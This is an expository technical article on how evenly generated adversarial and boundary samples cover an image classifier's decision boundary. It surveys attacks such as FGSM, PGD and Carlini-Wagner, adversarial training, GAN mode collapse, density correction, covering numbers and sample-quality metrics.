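# Even coverage of a classifier's decision boundary by generated adversarial examples

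## Classifiers, decision boundaries and generated adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two or more classes tie for the top score. Near the boundary, a small change to the input can change the predicted class. Attackers want such inputs, as do engineers who test classifiers, retrain them to resist attack or try to describe how they behave. Generative models, which turn random numbers into new images, can produce thousands of them. But a method that generates samples close to the boundary may place them all near the same small part of it.

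### The boundary between two classes

A classifier with $c$ classes takes a list $x$ of $D$ numbers and returns $c$ probabilities $f_1(x), \dots, f_c(x)$ that add up to 1. For an image from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, $D$ is 784, one number per pixel. A neural network first computes a raw score for each class, called the logit $Z_k(x)$, then uses the softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities: $f_k = e^{Z_k} / \sum_j e^{Z_j}$. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

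Karimi, Derr and Tang (2019), in *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, define the boundary between classes $s$ and $t$ as

$$b_{s,t} = \{x : f_s(x) = f_t(x)\}.$$

With two classes, this is exactly the set of inputs where both probabilities are 0.5. With more classes, the formula also includes inputs that are not on the decision boundary. For example, an input with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 satisfies it for the first two classes, but the classifier assigns that input to the third. So the relevant part of $b_{s,t}$ is where no other class scores higher than $s$ and $t$.

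Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN*, illustrate their method in the plane with two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds of points, one per class. If, for example, the clouds are centred at $(-2, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$, with equally many points in each and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the best possible classifier gives the right-hand class the probability $\sigma(4x_1)$, where $x_1$ is the horizontal coordinate and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Its decision boundary is the vertical axis, which is infinitely long, but nearly all the data lie at heights between $-3$ and $3$. For MNIST, the decision boundary is a curved surface, typically of 783 dimensions.

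### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input designed so that a classifier mislabels it but a person would not. People usually make one by adding a small perturbation to a natural input. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the output of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, by shifting each pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. They attribute this weakness to the nearly linear behavior of networks. Suppose a score is $w \cdot x$, a weighted sum of $n$ pixels whose weights have average size $m$. Moving every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$.

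Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this idea to any network in a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on the true label $y$, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which each pixel raises it. In the example in the plane, take the point $(1, 0.5)$, which the classifier assigns to the right-hand class with probability 0.98. FGSM with $\epsilon = 1.2$ moves it straight left to $(-0.2, 0.5)$, where that probability is 0.31, and the answer flips. The step length is fixed in advance, so the point overshoots the boundary by 0.2. With $\epsilon = 0.8$ it would have stopped short. (The toy case shows only the geometry, since no person can look at a point in the plane and see which cloud it came from.)

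Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of the same kind. After each step it pulls the point back into a small box around the original input, an operation written $\Pi$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x^t, y))\big).$$

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard strong attack of its kind. PGD searches for the highest loss anywhere in the box of allowed perturbations. It doesn't stop at the decision boundary, and usually ends some way beyond it.

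The attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced looks instead for the smallest change that works. It picks a target class $t$ and minimises

$$\|\delta\|_p + c \cdot g(x + \delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\, -\kappa\big).$$

The first term is the size of the change $\delta$. Carlini and Wagner built versions that measure size by the number of altered pixels ($L_0$), straight-line distance ($L_2$) and the largest change to any one pixel ($L_\infty$). The second term falls as the score of class $t$ rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, and a binary search finds the smallest weight $c$ for which the attack succeeds. $\kappa$ sets how far past a tie between these two scores the search should go. At $\kappa = 0$, their usual setting, the second term reaches zero as soon as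 the scores tie, so the result lies almost on the boundary. From $(1, 0.5)$ in the plane, the $L_2$ version would end at about $(0, 0.5)$.

The choice of attack therefore determines how near the boundary an adversarial example lies. In the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$ made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A network is undecided between classes on the boundary, so examples misclassified this confidently are not on it. Karimi and colleagues accordingly treat adversarial examples as near the boundary but not on it. A boundary sample is a generated input on or very near the boundary, and it differs from an adversarial example because the classifier need not misclassify it.

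Adversarial training uses attacks to repair the classifier. At each step of training, an attack alters the training inputs, and the network then learns to give the altered inputs their original labels. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with two nested parts,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big],$$

in which the attack searches the allowed perturbations $S$ for the highest loss $L$ and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to bring that loss down. PGD is the most widely used method for the inner search, according to *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024). The early gains were large. Training on FGSM examples cut the 89.4% error rate to 17.9% in 2014, and in 2017 PGD training gave more than 89% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour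 photographs in ten classes. The problem has outlived them: Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still count robustness to small bounded perturbations as "largely unsolved".

### Models that generate inputs

An attack has to run a new search for every point. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their attack, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. A trained generator is appealing largely because it needs only one pass through a network per sample.

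The best-known design is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. It has two networks. The generator $G$ takes a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers from some simple distribution, and turns it into an input $G(z)$ such as an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and returns the probability that it came from the real data. Training alternates between them on a single quantity:

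$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

One or more updates to $D$ make it better at telling real images from generated ones. An update to $G$ then shifts the generated images towards images that $D$ currently scores as real. For a fixed generator whose samples have density $p_g$, the best discriminator is $D(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$. If the generator matches the data perfectly, this equals ½ everywhere.

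A discriminator also has a decision boundary, but it separates real images from generated ones. The target classifier is the fixed, already trained classifier whose boundary is to be sampled, and that boundary separates classes such as threes and sevens. The name "boundary-seeking GAN" makes the two boundaries easy to confuse.

A conditional GAN lets a user choose the class of each generated example. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, fed the class label to both the generator and the discriminator, and their MNIST generator produced the digit given by the label. A later variant, the auxiliary classifier GAN, gives the discriminator a second output that predicts the class. With either design, a user can make sure that every class appears, but the variety within a class still depends on how training went.

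Work on boundaries also often uses autoencoders and variational autoencoders. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes an autoencoder as an encoder that compresses an input into a short latent vector and a decoder that rebuilds the input from it; training minimises the squared difference between the input and the copy. The variational autoencoder also pushes the latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution, so that a random vector decodes to something sensible.

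A diffusion model is a network trained to reverse a process that adds noise to training images in many small steps until nothing of the original remains. Starting from pure noise, the trained network can then produce a new image. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes diffusion models as the basis of state-of-the-art image generators.

### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a generator gives nearly the same output for many different latent vectors. The original GAN paper warns of it as "the Helvetica scenario". Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, distinguish it from mode dropping, in which whole kinds of data never appear, and give an explanation that covers both. If a single boundary in the discriminator separates all the real images from all the generated ones, the generator can lower its loss by moving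 every sample just past that boundary, no matter where the samples cross it. On a test set with 1,000 distinct kinds of image, a generator trained with the classic loss produced 693 of them, even with penalties that kept training stable. A generator trained with a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one produced all 1,000.

The same reasoning applies to a generator whose loss rewards only closeness to a target classifier's boundary. Every point on the boundary scores equally well, so a generator that always returned the same boundary point would score perfectly.

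A generator may reach every part of its target and still spread its samples unevenly. Lin, Huang and Liu (2026), in *Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs*, trained small GANs on points from a ring in the plane, a useful stand-in for a decision boundary because both are thin curves. They measured recall, which measures whether generated samples reach the places where real data lie, and coverage, the share of real points that the generated samples cover. A GAN with a standard stabilising penalty had a recall of 0.948 and a coverage of 0.372, so its samples reached nearly all of the ring but crowded into parts of it. Adding a third network, trained to tell which latent vector had produced each output, raised coverage to 0.841 and left recall almost unchanged at 0.944. However, these GANs learned from points already on the ring, and nobody has such data for the boundary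 of an image classifier.

Mode collapse also occurs outside GANs. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *DiverseGRPO* that image generators tuned towards a reward drift into similar faces and camera angles. A generator tuned towards a classifier's boundary also optimises a score, so this finding is a reason to check its samples for variety.

### One point or a spread of points

An attack finds one point near one input, so running it on many inputs gives many points whose spread comes from the inputs. For example, suppose the decision boundary is the vertical axis of the plane, and an attack moves each of 1,000 data points horizontally onto it. Each point keeps its height. If the heights follow a standard normal distribution, about 680 of the points land between $-1$ and $1$ and only about three land more than 3 from the centre, even though the boundary is the same along its whole length.

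Repeating an attack on a single input improves coverage only near that input. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points in the box around one image. The runs ended at points about as far apart as random points in the box, with almost the same loss. Each run therefore returns just one of many different points around the image.

A generator replaces the list of points with a distribution, whose density along the boundary depends on how training turned out. Drawing the latent vectors evenly does not make the outputs even, because the generator stretches some regions of latent space (the space those vectors come from) and squeezes others. A GAN also has no formula for the density of its samples, a disadvantage that Goodfellow and colleagues note, so one has to estimate the density from the samples.

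How evenly samples cover the boundary matters most directly for training. Sun and colleagues argue that any one attack finds only some of the directions in which an input is vulnerable, which would explain why a network trained against that attack can stay weak against others. They suggest that boundary samples might represent almost all of those directions. For this to hold, the samples must be spread along the boundary as well as close to it. If they cluster in one part of the boundary, training on them corrects that part and may leave the rest unchanged.

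When adversarial examples are used to test a classifier, a sample concentrated in one part of the decision boundary can find the same fault repeatedly and miss others. Such a sample is a poor guide to security because an attacker can search elsewhere. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that an attacker can often reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing. Uneven coverage also limits attempts to describe a classifier. Karimi and colleagues want to characterise a whole boundary from points on it, but points concentrated in one part describe only that part. Perfectly even coverage does not suit every purpose, however, since an engineer who cares about mistakes on typical inputs may well prefer samples that are dense where the data are dense.

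Three properties should be distinguished. The first, closeness, is how near a sample is to the boundary. It can be measured by distance in input space or by the gap between the two class probabilities, and these measures can give different results. In the plane example, where the class probability is $\sigma(4x_1)$, a point 0.1 from the boundary $x_1 = 0$ has a probability gap of about 0.2. With the steeper $\sigma(40x_1)$, the boundary is the same, but the gap at that point is about 0.96.

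Coverage is how much of the boundary has a sample nearby. Evenness also requires the density of samples to be constant along the boundary. Realism is how much a sample resembles real data. Karimi and colleagues use two criteria for a good sample, closeness to the boundary and realism, and neither measures how samples are spread along the boundary.

A set of examples can meet one of the three criteria and fail another. A thousand copies of the point $(0, 0)$ lie on the boundary but cover almost none of it. Points at equal intervals up the axis to a height of 1,000 are close to the boundary and evenly spread, but nearly all of them are far from any data. New samples from the two clouds are as realistic as possible, but only about one in a hundred falls within 0.1 of the boundary.

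Realism also limits how much of the boundary is worth covering. A classifier divides the whole input space into regions, including the vast part that looks like static to a person. Karimi and colleagues exclude that part because the network learned its regions from real data and because realistic inputs near the boundary are the ones that can cause harm in use.

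## What even coverage means and how many samples it takes

Coverage depends on a choice of distance, and evenness on a choice of how to measure area. Write $B$ for the part of the target classifier's decision boundary that someone wants to cover, and $X$ for a finite set of samples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, define a $\delta$-cover of a surface as a finite set of points such that every point of the surface lies within $\delta$ of at least one of them. If $X$ falls short of that, its coverage is the share of the boundary that it does reach:

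$$C_\delta(X) = \frac{\text{area}\{b \in B : \|b - x\| \le \delta \text{ for some } x \in X\}}{\text{area}(B)}.$$

A sampler is even if any two patches of boundary with the same area receive the same number of samples on average. *Sampling From A Manifold* (Diaconis, Holmes and Shahshahani, 2012) explains area in any number of dimensions as the volume of a slightly thickened surface divided by its thickness, in the limit as the thickness shrinks to zero.

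A $\delta$-cover can be very uneven, and an even sampler leaves gaps by chance. When 25 samples fall evenly at random on a square patch divided into 25 equal cells, about nine cells stay empty on average. Hitting all 25 cells takes about 95 samples on average.

### Which boundary, and in which space

Covering the whole boundary is usually the wrong goal. In the example of two Gaussian clouds, the boundary is infinitely long, so no finite set of samples can cover it and no probability distribution can be spread evenly over it. For images, the boundary's area is finite because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, but nearly all of that area consists of inputs that look like static, which Karimi and colleagues exclude.

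The obvious alternative is to cover only the part of the boundary near real data, but "near" can be defined in two ways. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) summarises earlier work in which real images lie close to a surface of much lower dimension than pixel space, and decision boundaries pass very close to those images. Several of the papers it reviews also found that adversarial examples lie off this surface. The narrower definition includes only boundary points that are themselves realistic images. If the image surface has $k$ dimensions, these points typically form a set of $k-1$ dimensions. The broader definition includes every boundary point within some small distance of a realistic image, which for MNIST is still a set of 783 dimensions. An engineer looking for natural images that confuse a classifier wants the narrower set, while a defender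 against small perturbations needs the broader one.

A third version of the boundary lies in the latent space of a generator. If $G$ maps a latent vector $z$ to an image and $g$ is the gap between two class scores, then $\{z : g(G(z)) = 0\}$ is the boundary in latent space. It has one dimension fewer than the latent space, so it is far easier to search than the boundary in pixel space. But it contains only boundary points the generator can produce, and samples spread evenly in latent space may not be evenly spread in pixel space.

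Diaconis and colleagues show how large this distortion can be with a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, where two angles describe each point. With a ring radius of 1 and a tube radius of 0.9, a small step in the angles covers 19 times as much area on the outer rim as on the inner one. If both angles are drawn uniformly, the samples are therefore 19 times as dense on the inner rim. Drawing the angles with a density proportional to the local stretch in area corrects this. The same correction works in principle for a generator, whose stretch comes from its matrix of derivatives at each latent vector.

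Shifting an image by one pixel can move it a long way in pixel space, although a person sees no difference, as Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. Researchers therefore often compare images by the features that a trained network extracts from them. Evenness in feature space is a fourth target, and a set of examples that meets it generally doesn't meet the other three.

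### Why a closeness penalty cannot spread samples

Let $g(x)$ be the score gap between two classes, for example the difference between their logits, so that $g = 0$ on the boundary between them. Training a generator to minimise the average squared gap, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[g(x)^2]$, where $q$ is the distribution of its outputs, does not ensure even coverage. The average reaches its minimum of zero whenever all the outputs lie on the boundary, even if the generator has collapsed and returns a single point.

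The gradient doesn't spread the samples evenly either. The derivative of $g^2$ with respect to $x$ is $2g\nabla g$, and $\nabla g$ is perpendicular to the surfaces on which $g$ is constant. Gradient descent therefore moves each sample towards the boundary, not along it, and stops there. Each sample's term in the average is also independent of where the other samples are, so nothing pushes crowded samples apart.

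Other penalties of this kind are also equally small everywhere on the boundary, so any spread in the output has to come from some other part of the training. One example is the confusion distance in GASTeN, a method that trains a GAN to produce images a classifier is unsure about. With two classes, the same is true of the Kullback–Leibler penalty in the boundary conditional GAN of Sun and colleagues.

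### Sampling within a band of scores

Without a generator, one can draw inputs evenly from a region of space and keep those with $|g(x)| < \epsilon$. The density of the kept inputs along the boundary depends on how steeply the score $g$ changes, so they may not cover the boundary evenly.

Take a small patch of boundary with area $dA$ around a point $b$. Moving a distance $t$ straight out from the patch changes $g$ by about $|\nabla g(b)|\,t$. The band therefore extends about $\epsilon / |\nabla g(b)|$ on each side, and the volume over the patch is

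$$\frac{2\epsilon}{|\nabla g(b)|}\, dA.$$

The samples fill this volume evenly, so their density along the boundary becomes proportional to $1/|\nabla g|$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Where $g$ is steep, the band around the boundary is thin and gets fewer samples.

For instance, a boundary might consist of two segments of length 1, with gradient 10 along one and 1 along the other. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the band is 0.01 wide around the steep segment and 0.1 wide around the shallow one, so 1/11 of the samples fall around the steep segment and 10/11 around the shallow one. Shrinking $\epsilon$ brings the samples closer to the boundary but does not change these shares.

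The exact tool behind this argument is the co-area formula, which computes a volume integral by slicing space into surfaces of constant $g$. *Long-time convergence of an Adaptive Biasing Force method* (2007) gives it for a single function as

$$\int \phi(x)\, |\nabla g(x)|\, dx = \int \left( \int_{\{g = z\}} \phi \, d\sigma \right) dz,$$

where $d\sigma$ is surface area. Dividing $\phi$ by $|\nabla g|$ gives the result above. The gradient must not vanish on the boundary, since the band would otherwise be infinitely wide there to first order.

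A band of constant width, containing all points within distance $\epsilon$ of the boundary, would give an even sample. The two bands shrink to the same boundary but leave different densities on it. *The Right Measure for Physics-Constrained Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects this to the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, which is that conditioning on an event of probability zero has no single answer until the way of taking the limit is specified.

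The choice between logits and probabilities matters less, at least with two classes. There, $f_s - f_t = \tanh((Z_s - Z_t)/2)$ has slope ½ at every tie, so both gaps give the same density. With $c$ classes, the gradient of the probability gap has an extra factor $f_s + f_t$, which ranges from $2/c$ to 1 on the boundary. For ten classes with equal logit slopes, a band in the probability gap can be five times as dense where all ten nearly tie as where two have almost all the probability.

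### What an ideal generator would produce

A generator for realistic boundary samples has to balance two aims, closeness to the boundary and resemblance to the data. Let $p$ be the density of real data. A natural objective is

$$F(q) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[g(x)^2], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \int q \log \frac{q}{p}.$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the weight on closeness. Because of the first term, a generator that collapses to a point can no longer score perfectly. Combining the two terms under one logarithm gives

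$$F(q) = \int q \log \frac{q}{p\, e^{-\beta g^2}} = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta) - \log Z_\beta, \qquad q_\beta = \frac{p\, e^{-\beta g^2}}{Z_\beta},$$

where $Z_\beta$ is the constant that makes $q_\beta$ integrate to 1. Only the divergence on the right depends on $q$, and it is smallest at $q = q_\beta$. So the best possible output is the data distribution, damped by $e^{-\beta g^2}$ away from the boundary.

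As $\beta$ grows, $q_\beta$ gathers on the boundary. Over a patch at $b$, the gap is again about $|\nabla g(b)|\,t$, so the mass there is

$$p(b)\, dA \int e^{-\beta |\nabla g(b)|^2 t^2}\, dt = \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{\beta}}\; \frac{p(b)}{|\nabla g(b)|}\, dA.$$

The factor $\sqrt{\pi/\beta}$ is the same everywhere, so it cancels and leaves a density proportional to $p/|\nabla g|$. Xu and colleagues prove this limit for smooth constraints whose gradients do not degenerate. *Monte Carlo with Soft Constraints* (2022) derives the same surface factor with a shorter argument, for a target with no data density.

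So even a perfectly trained generator with unlimited capacity puts more samples where the data are dense and fewer where the slope is steep. In the two-segment example, suppose real data are five times as dense along the steep segment. The ratio of samples on the steep segment to samples on the other is then $5/10$ to $1/1$, so the steep segment gets a third of the samples. In the two-cloud example, the logit gap is $4x_1$, so the slope is constant and only the data density matters. The ideal generator then spreads its samples along the line the same way as the attack that moves every data point horizontally onto it.

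Xu and colleagues tested the slope factor on physics problems, where the constraint is an equation instead of a tie between classes. In a four-dimensional problem whose gradient varied in length by a factor of 4.2, they built a reference by drawing from $p$ and keeping points in a very narrow band. They measured error in multiples of the distance between two halves of that reference. The error was 2.5 for a sampler that included the slope factor and 21 for one that left it out. On another problem, where the slope varied mildly, the errors were similar, at 1.8 with the factor and 2.2 without it. Xu and colleagues want the density $p/|\nabla g|$ because it is correct when a physical law holds up to small errors, whereas someone who wants even coverage has to remove the slope factor.

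### Correcting the density

The correction is easy to write down. A sample from $p/|\nabla g|$ gets the weight

$$w(b) \propto \frac{|\nabla g(b)|}{p(b)},$$

which cancels both factors. For samples from an even band, $p$ is constant and the weight is just $|\nabla g|$.

Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the classifier. The density of real images is harder to get, because nobody has a formula for it and a GAN does not provide one. Some generators are reversible, meaning each image corresponds to exactly one latent vector, so a change-of-variables formula gives the density of their outputs. But I don't expect that density to match the density of real images where training data are scarce, which is often where the boundary between well-separated classes runs.

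A real generator also never quite reaches the ideal distribution, so weights derived from the ideal formula correct for the wrong density. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem when they moved samples to the nearest point of the constraint surface and then reweighted them by the slope factor alone. The error rose from 9 to 16 times the noise level, because moving the samples had distorted their density in a way that depended on curvature.

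Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. Of 1,100 band samples on the two segments, 100 land on the steep one and need a weight of 10 each. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the weighted set is equivalent to about 364 evenly distributed samples. Weighting also can't correct for a stretch of boundary that received no samples.

Another approach avoids $p$ by walking along the boundary. The sampler of Xu and colleagues takes a random step in the plane tangent to the surface, returns to the surface along the normal direction, and then accepts or rejects the move so that the long-run density matches a chosen target. If the target is constant, the walk covers the boundary evenly. The accept-or-reject step matters because a walk without it can be uneven. Diaconis and colleagues warn that repeatedly moving to a random surface point within a fixed distance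 gives each point a density proportional to the area of surface within that distance, so on a line segment the ends would get half the density of the middle.

Such a walk needs a smooth surface, and if the boundary has several separate pieces, it may never leave the one it starts on. Xu and colleagues ran their exact sampler in at most 16 dimensions, whereas MNIST has 784. They also found that a standard sampler for the soft density $p\,e^{-\beta g^2}$ got stuck when $\beta$ was large, so the ideal distribution is hard to sample from even when its formula is known.

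### How many points a cover takes

Suppose the part of the boundary to be covered is a flat $k$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate (the sup norm). The points within 0.1 of a sample form a cube of side 0.2. Five of these fit along each side, so $5^k$ samples can cover the whole cube. Fewer samples can't, because each covers at most $0.2^k$ of the volume.

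| Dimension $k$ | Points needed at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | about 95 trillion |
| 783 | about $10^{547}$ |

The last row uses the dimension of the MNIST boundary in pixel space. Halving the radius multiplies the count by $2^k$, which is 1,024 for $k = 10$. Straight-line distance is stricter. The grid that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell construct for a unit cube has $(\sqrt{k}/2\delta)^k$ points, or about a trillion for $k = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$.

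These counts are for perfectly placed points. Random sampling takes more points, and uneven random sampling takes still more. In the earlier example, the steep segment gets 1/11 of the samples instead of half, so filling it to a given density takes 5.5 times as many samples in total. Even coverage at a fine radius is therefore realistic only for a low-dimensional piece of the boundary, whichever generator is used.

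### Covering the neighbourhood of the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove several results about covering the data rather than the decision boundary. They assume each class lies on its own $k$-dimensional surface in a $d$-dimensional space, and that the surfaces don't touch. A classifier is robust at radius $\epsilon$ if it correctly labels every point within $\epsilon$ of these surfaces, a region they call a tube. Their ideal boundary, the decision axis, consists of points equally close to two classes and no closer to any other. The shortest distance from the data to the decision axis is $r$.

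If the training points form a $\delta$-cover of the data with $\delta \le 2(r - \epsilon)$, then a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, is correct on the whole tube. An idealised form of adversarial training that guarantees the right label only within $r$ of each training point needs $\delta \le r - \epsilon$. This factor of two matters because the number of points needed for a cover grows exponentially with dimension. For two parallel flat surfaces a distance 2 apart, with $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, the idealised learner needs about 135 times as many points as the nearest-neighbour classifier.

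Covering the tube is harder than covering the data. For a flat $k$-dimensional surface with sides of length $L$, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show that covering its tube of radius 1 with balls of radius 1 takes at least

$$n \ge \frac{\Gamma(d/2 + 1)}{\pi^{k/2}\, \Gamma((d-k)/2 + 1)}\, L^k$$

points, where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. For $k = 2$ this simplifies to $dL^2/2\pi$. With $L = 10$, a grid of 64 points covers the flat square itself, in any number of dimensions. Covering its tube takes at least 160 points when $d = 10$ and about 12,500 when $d = 784$.

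These results don't give a sample count for the boundary of a trained network, which may be far from the decision axis. They do bear on covering the part of the boundary near the data, because the boundary points within $\epsilon$ of real images lie inside a tube of this kind, and samples that cover the images may not cover those points at a radius close to $\epsilon$. A much larger radius avoids this problem, since if every image is within $\eta$ of some sample, then every point of the tube is within $\eta + \epsilon$ of one. The results also don't show that adversarial training fails in practice, because a real network may classify points correctly outside the balls it trained on.

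### Recovering the boundary's topology

Learning the boundary's topology, meaning how many separate pieces and holes it has, is a less demanding aim than even coverage. In *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning*, Li, Dasarathy and colleagues (2020) give conditions under which labelled samples are enough to do this. Their method joins nearby samples of one class into a mesh, using only samples that have a neighbour of the other class within a distance $\gamma$.

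The theorem concerns two classes and makes three main assumptions. The boundary must be a smooth surface with a positive $\tau$, a length that is small if the surface bends sharply or nearly touches itself (for a circle, $\tau$ is the radius). The classes may overlap only within a distance $w$ of the boundary, with $w < (\sqrt{9} - \sqrt{8})\tau \approx 0.17\tau$. And each class must have enough probability near every boundary point. If $\gamma < 0.17\tau - w$, the mesh has the same topology as the boundary with probability at least $1 - \alpha$ once the number of data points exceeds

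$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \frac{1}{P(y)\,\rho_y} \left[ \log(2N_{\gamma/4}) + \log \frac{1}{1 - \sqrt{1-\alpha}} \right],$$

provided that the method also queries enough labels. Here $N_{\gamma/4}$ is the number of balls of radius $\gamma/4$ needed to cover the boundary, and $\rho_y$ is a lower bound on the probability that a point of class $y$ falls in any one such ball.

For a circular boundary of radius 1 in a 5-by-5 square, with data spread evenly over the square and no overlap between classes, about 74 balls cover the circle at the required radius. For a 90% guarantee, the formula gives roughly 70,000 random data points, because so few of them land near any given ball. That number is sufficient, but far fewer may be enough in practice. In an experiment with 2,000 points and a boundary made of two loops, Li and colleagues queried half the labels and recovered the same topology as the full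 set gives. Their method needs fewer labels because it repeatedly queries the midpoint of the shortest path between two points with different labels.

When sampling a target classifier, the classifier provides the labels, so the difficulty is in getting the samples. The theorem also concerns a different boundary, the one where the two classes are truly equally likely, which a trained network only approximates. Many networks also violate the smoothness assumption. A network built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, divides the input space into regions and is linear on each, so its boundary is made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. At a kink, $\tau$ is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

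Even where the theorem applies, it requires a cover but doesn't require the samples to be evenly spaced. Samples can be a thousand times denser on one side of the circle than on the other and still be enough to show that it is a circle.

### Boundaries in separate pieces

Even coverage is also harder for a generator if the boundary near the data is in several separate pieces. This can happen even when the whole boundary is connected, because the inputs that join the pieces may be unlike anything in the training set. A standard generator is a continuous function of a latent vector drawn from a single Gaussian. Continuous functions map connected sets to connected sets, so a generator that places samples on two separate pieces must also place some between them.

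Jang, Jha and Jha (2020) build a theorem on this fact in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*. They assume that the data lie on $n_X$ separate surfaces, blurred by noise that is small compared with the gaps between classes, and that the latent distribution is a mixture of $n_Z$ Gaussians. They conclude that if $n_Z < n_X$, then for a suitable density threshold, the region where generated samples are dense has a different number of pieces from the region where real data are dense. They infer that the generator must produce some points that the data distribution would rarely produce.

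The conclusion is safest as a statement about the image of the dense part of latent space, and is too strong as a statement about the density of the outputs. If noise such as a Gaussian gives the target some density everywhere, a continuous map can match the target exactly by stretching latent space enormously across the gaps. An exact match is impossible if samples must lie exactly on separate pieces of boundary, but the error can still be small. Suppose the target is the two intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3, and the latent variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A generator can cross the gap while the latent variable moves by 0.001, so only one sample in a thousand lands in between. This requires a slope of 1,000 there, which may be hard for a neural network to learn.

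The problem appears in practice. Jang and colleagues trained reversible generators on three toy data sets in the plane, each made of two or three separate curves. They then moved points off the curves and used each generator to return them. When the latent distribution had one Gaussian per curve and training matched each Gaussian to its own curve, the average error fell from 0.647 to 0.148 on the first set, from 1.523 to 0.443 on the second and from 0.699 to 0.180 on the third. The same remedy would suit a boundary in pieces, but it requires knowing the number of pieces. Class labels supply that number for data, but finding it for a boundary takes samples that already cover every piece.

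### Metrics for generated samples

Researchers who train ordinary generators have standard ways to check variety, all of which compare generated samples with real ones. The best known is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes both sets of images through a trained network, summarises each set of features by its mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and computes

$$\|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

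with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. Naeem and colleagues object that a single number mixes up realism and variety. It also ignores everything except means and covariances. Three equally spaced points on a circle, repeated forever, have the same mean and covariance as an even sample of the whole circle. Computed on plane coordinates, their distance is zero.

Precision and recall measure the two qualities separately. In the version Naeem and colleagues describe, each real sample gets a ball that reaches to its $K$-th nearest real neighbour, and the union of these balls is treated as the region of real data. Precision is the share of generated samples inside that region. Recall is the share of real samples inside balls drawn the same way around the generated samples. A single outlier can inflate either number, because a point far from its neighbours gets a very large ball.

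Naeem and colleagues therefore proposed density and coverage, which use balls around real samples only. With $N$ real samples $x_i$, $M$ generated samples $y_j$ and $B_i$ the ball around $x_i$,

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{KM} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{some } y_j \in B_i].$$

Density counts how many real balls contain each generated sample, so one oversized ball adds little. Coverage is the share of real samples with a generated sample nearby. This differs from the boundary coverage $C_\delta$, which is a share of area. If the real and generated distributions are identical, the expected density is 1 and the expected coverage approaches $1 - 1/2^K$ for large samples of equal size, or about 0.97 for $K = 5$.

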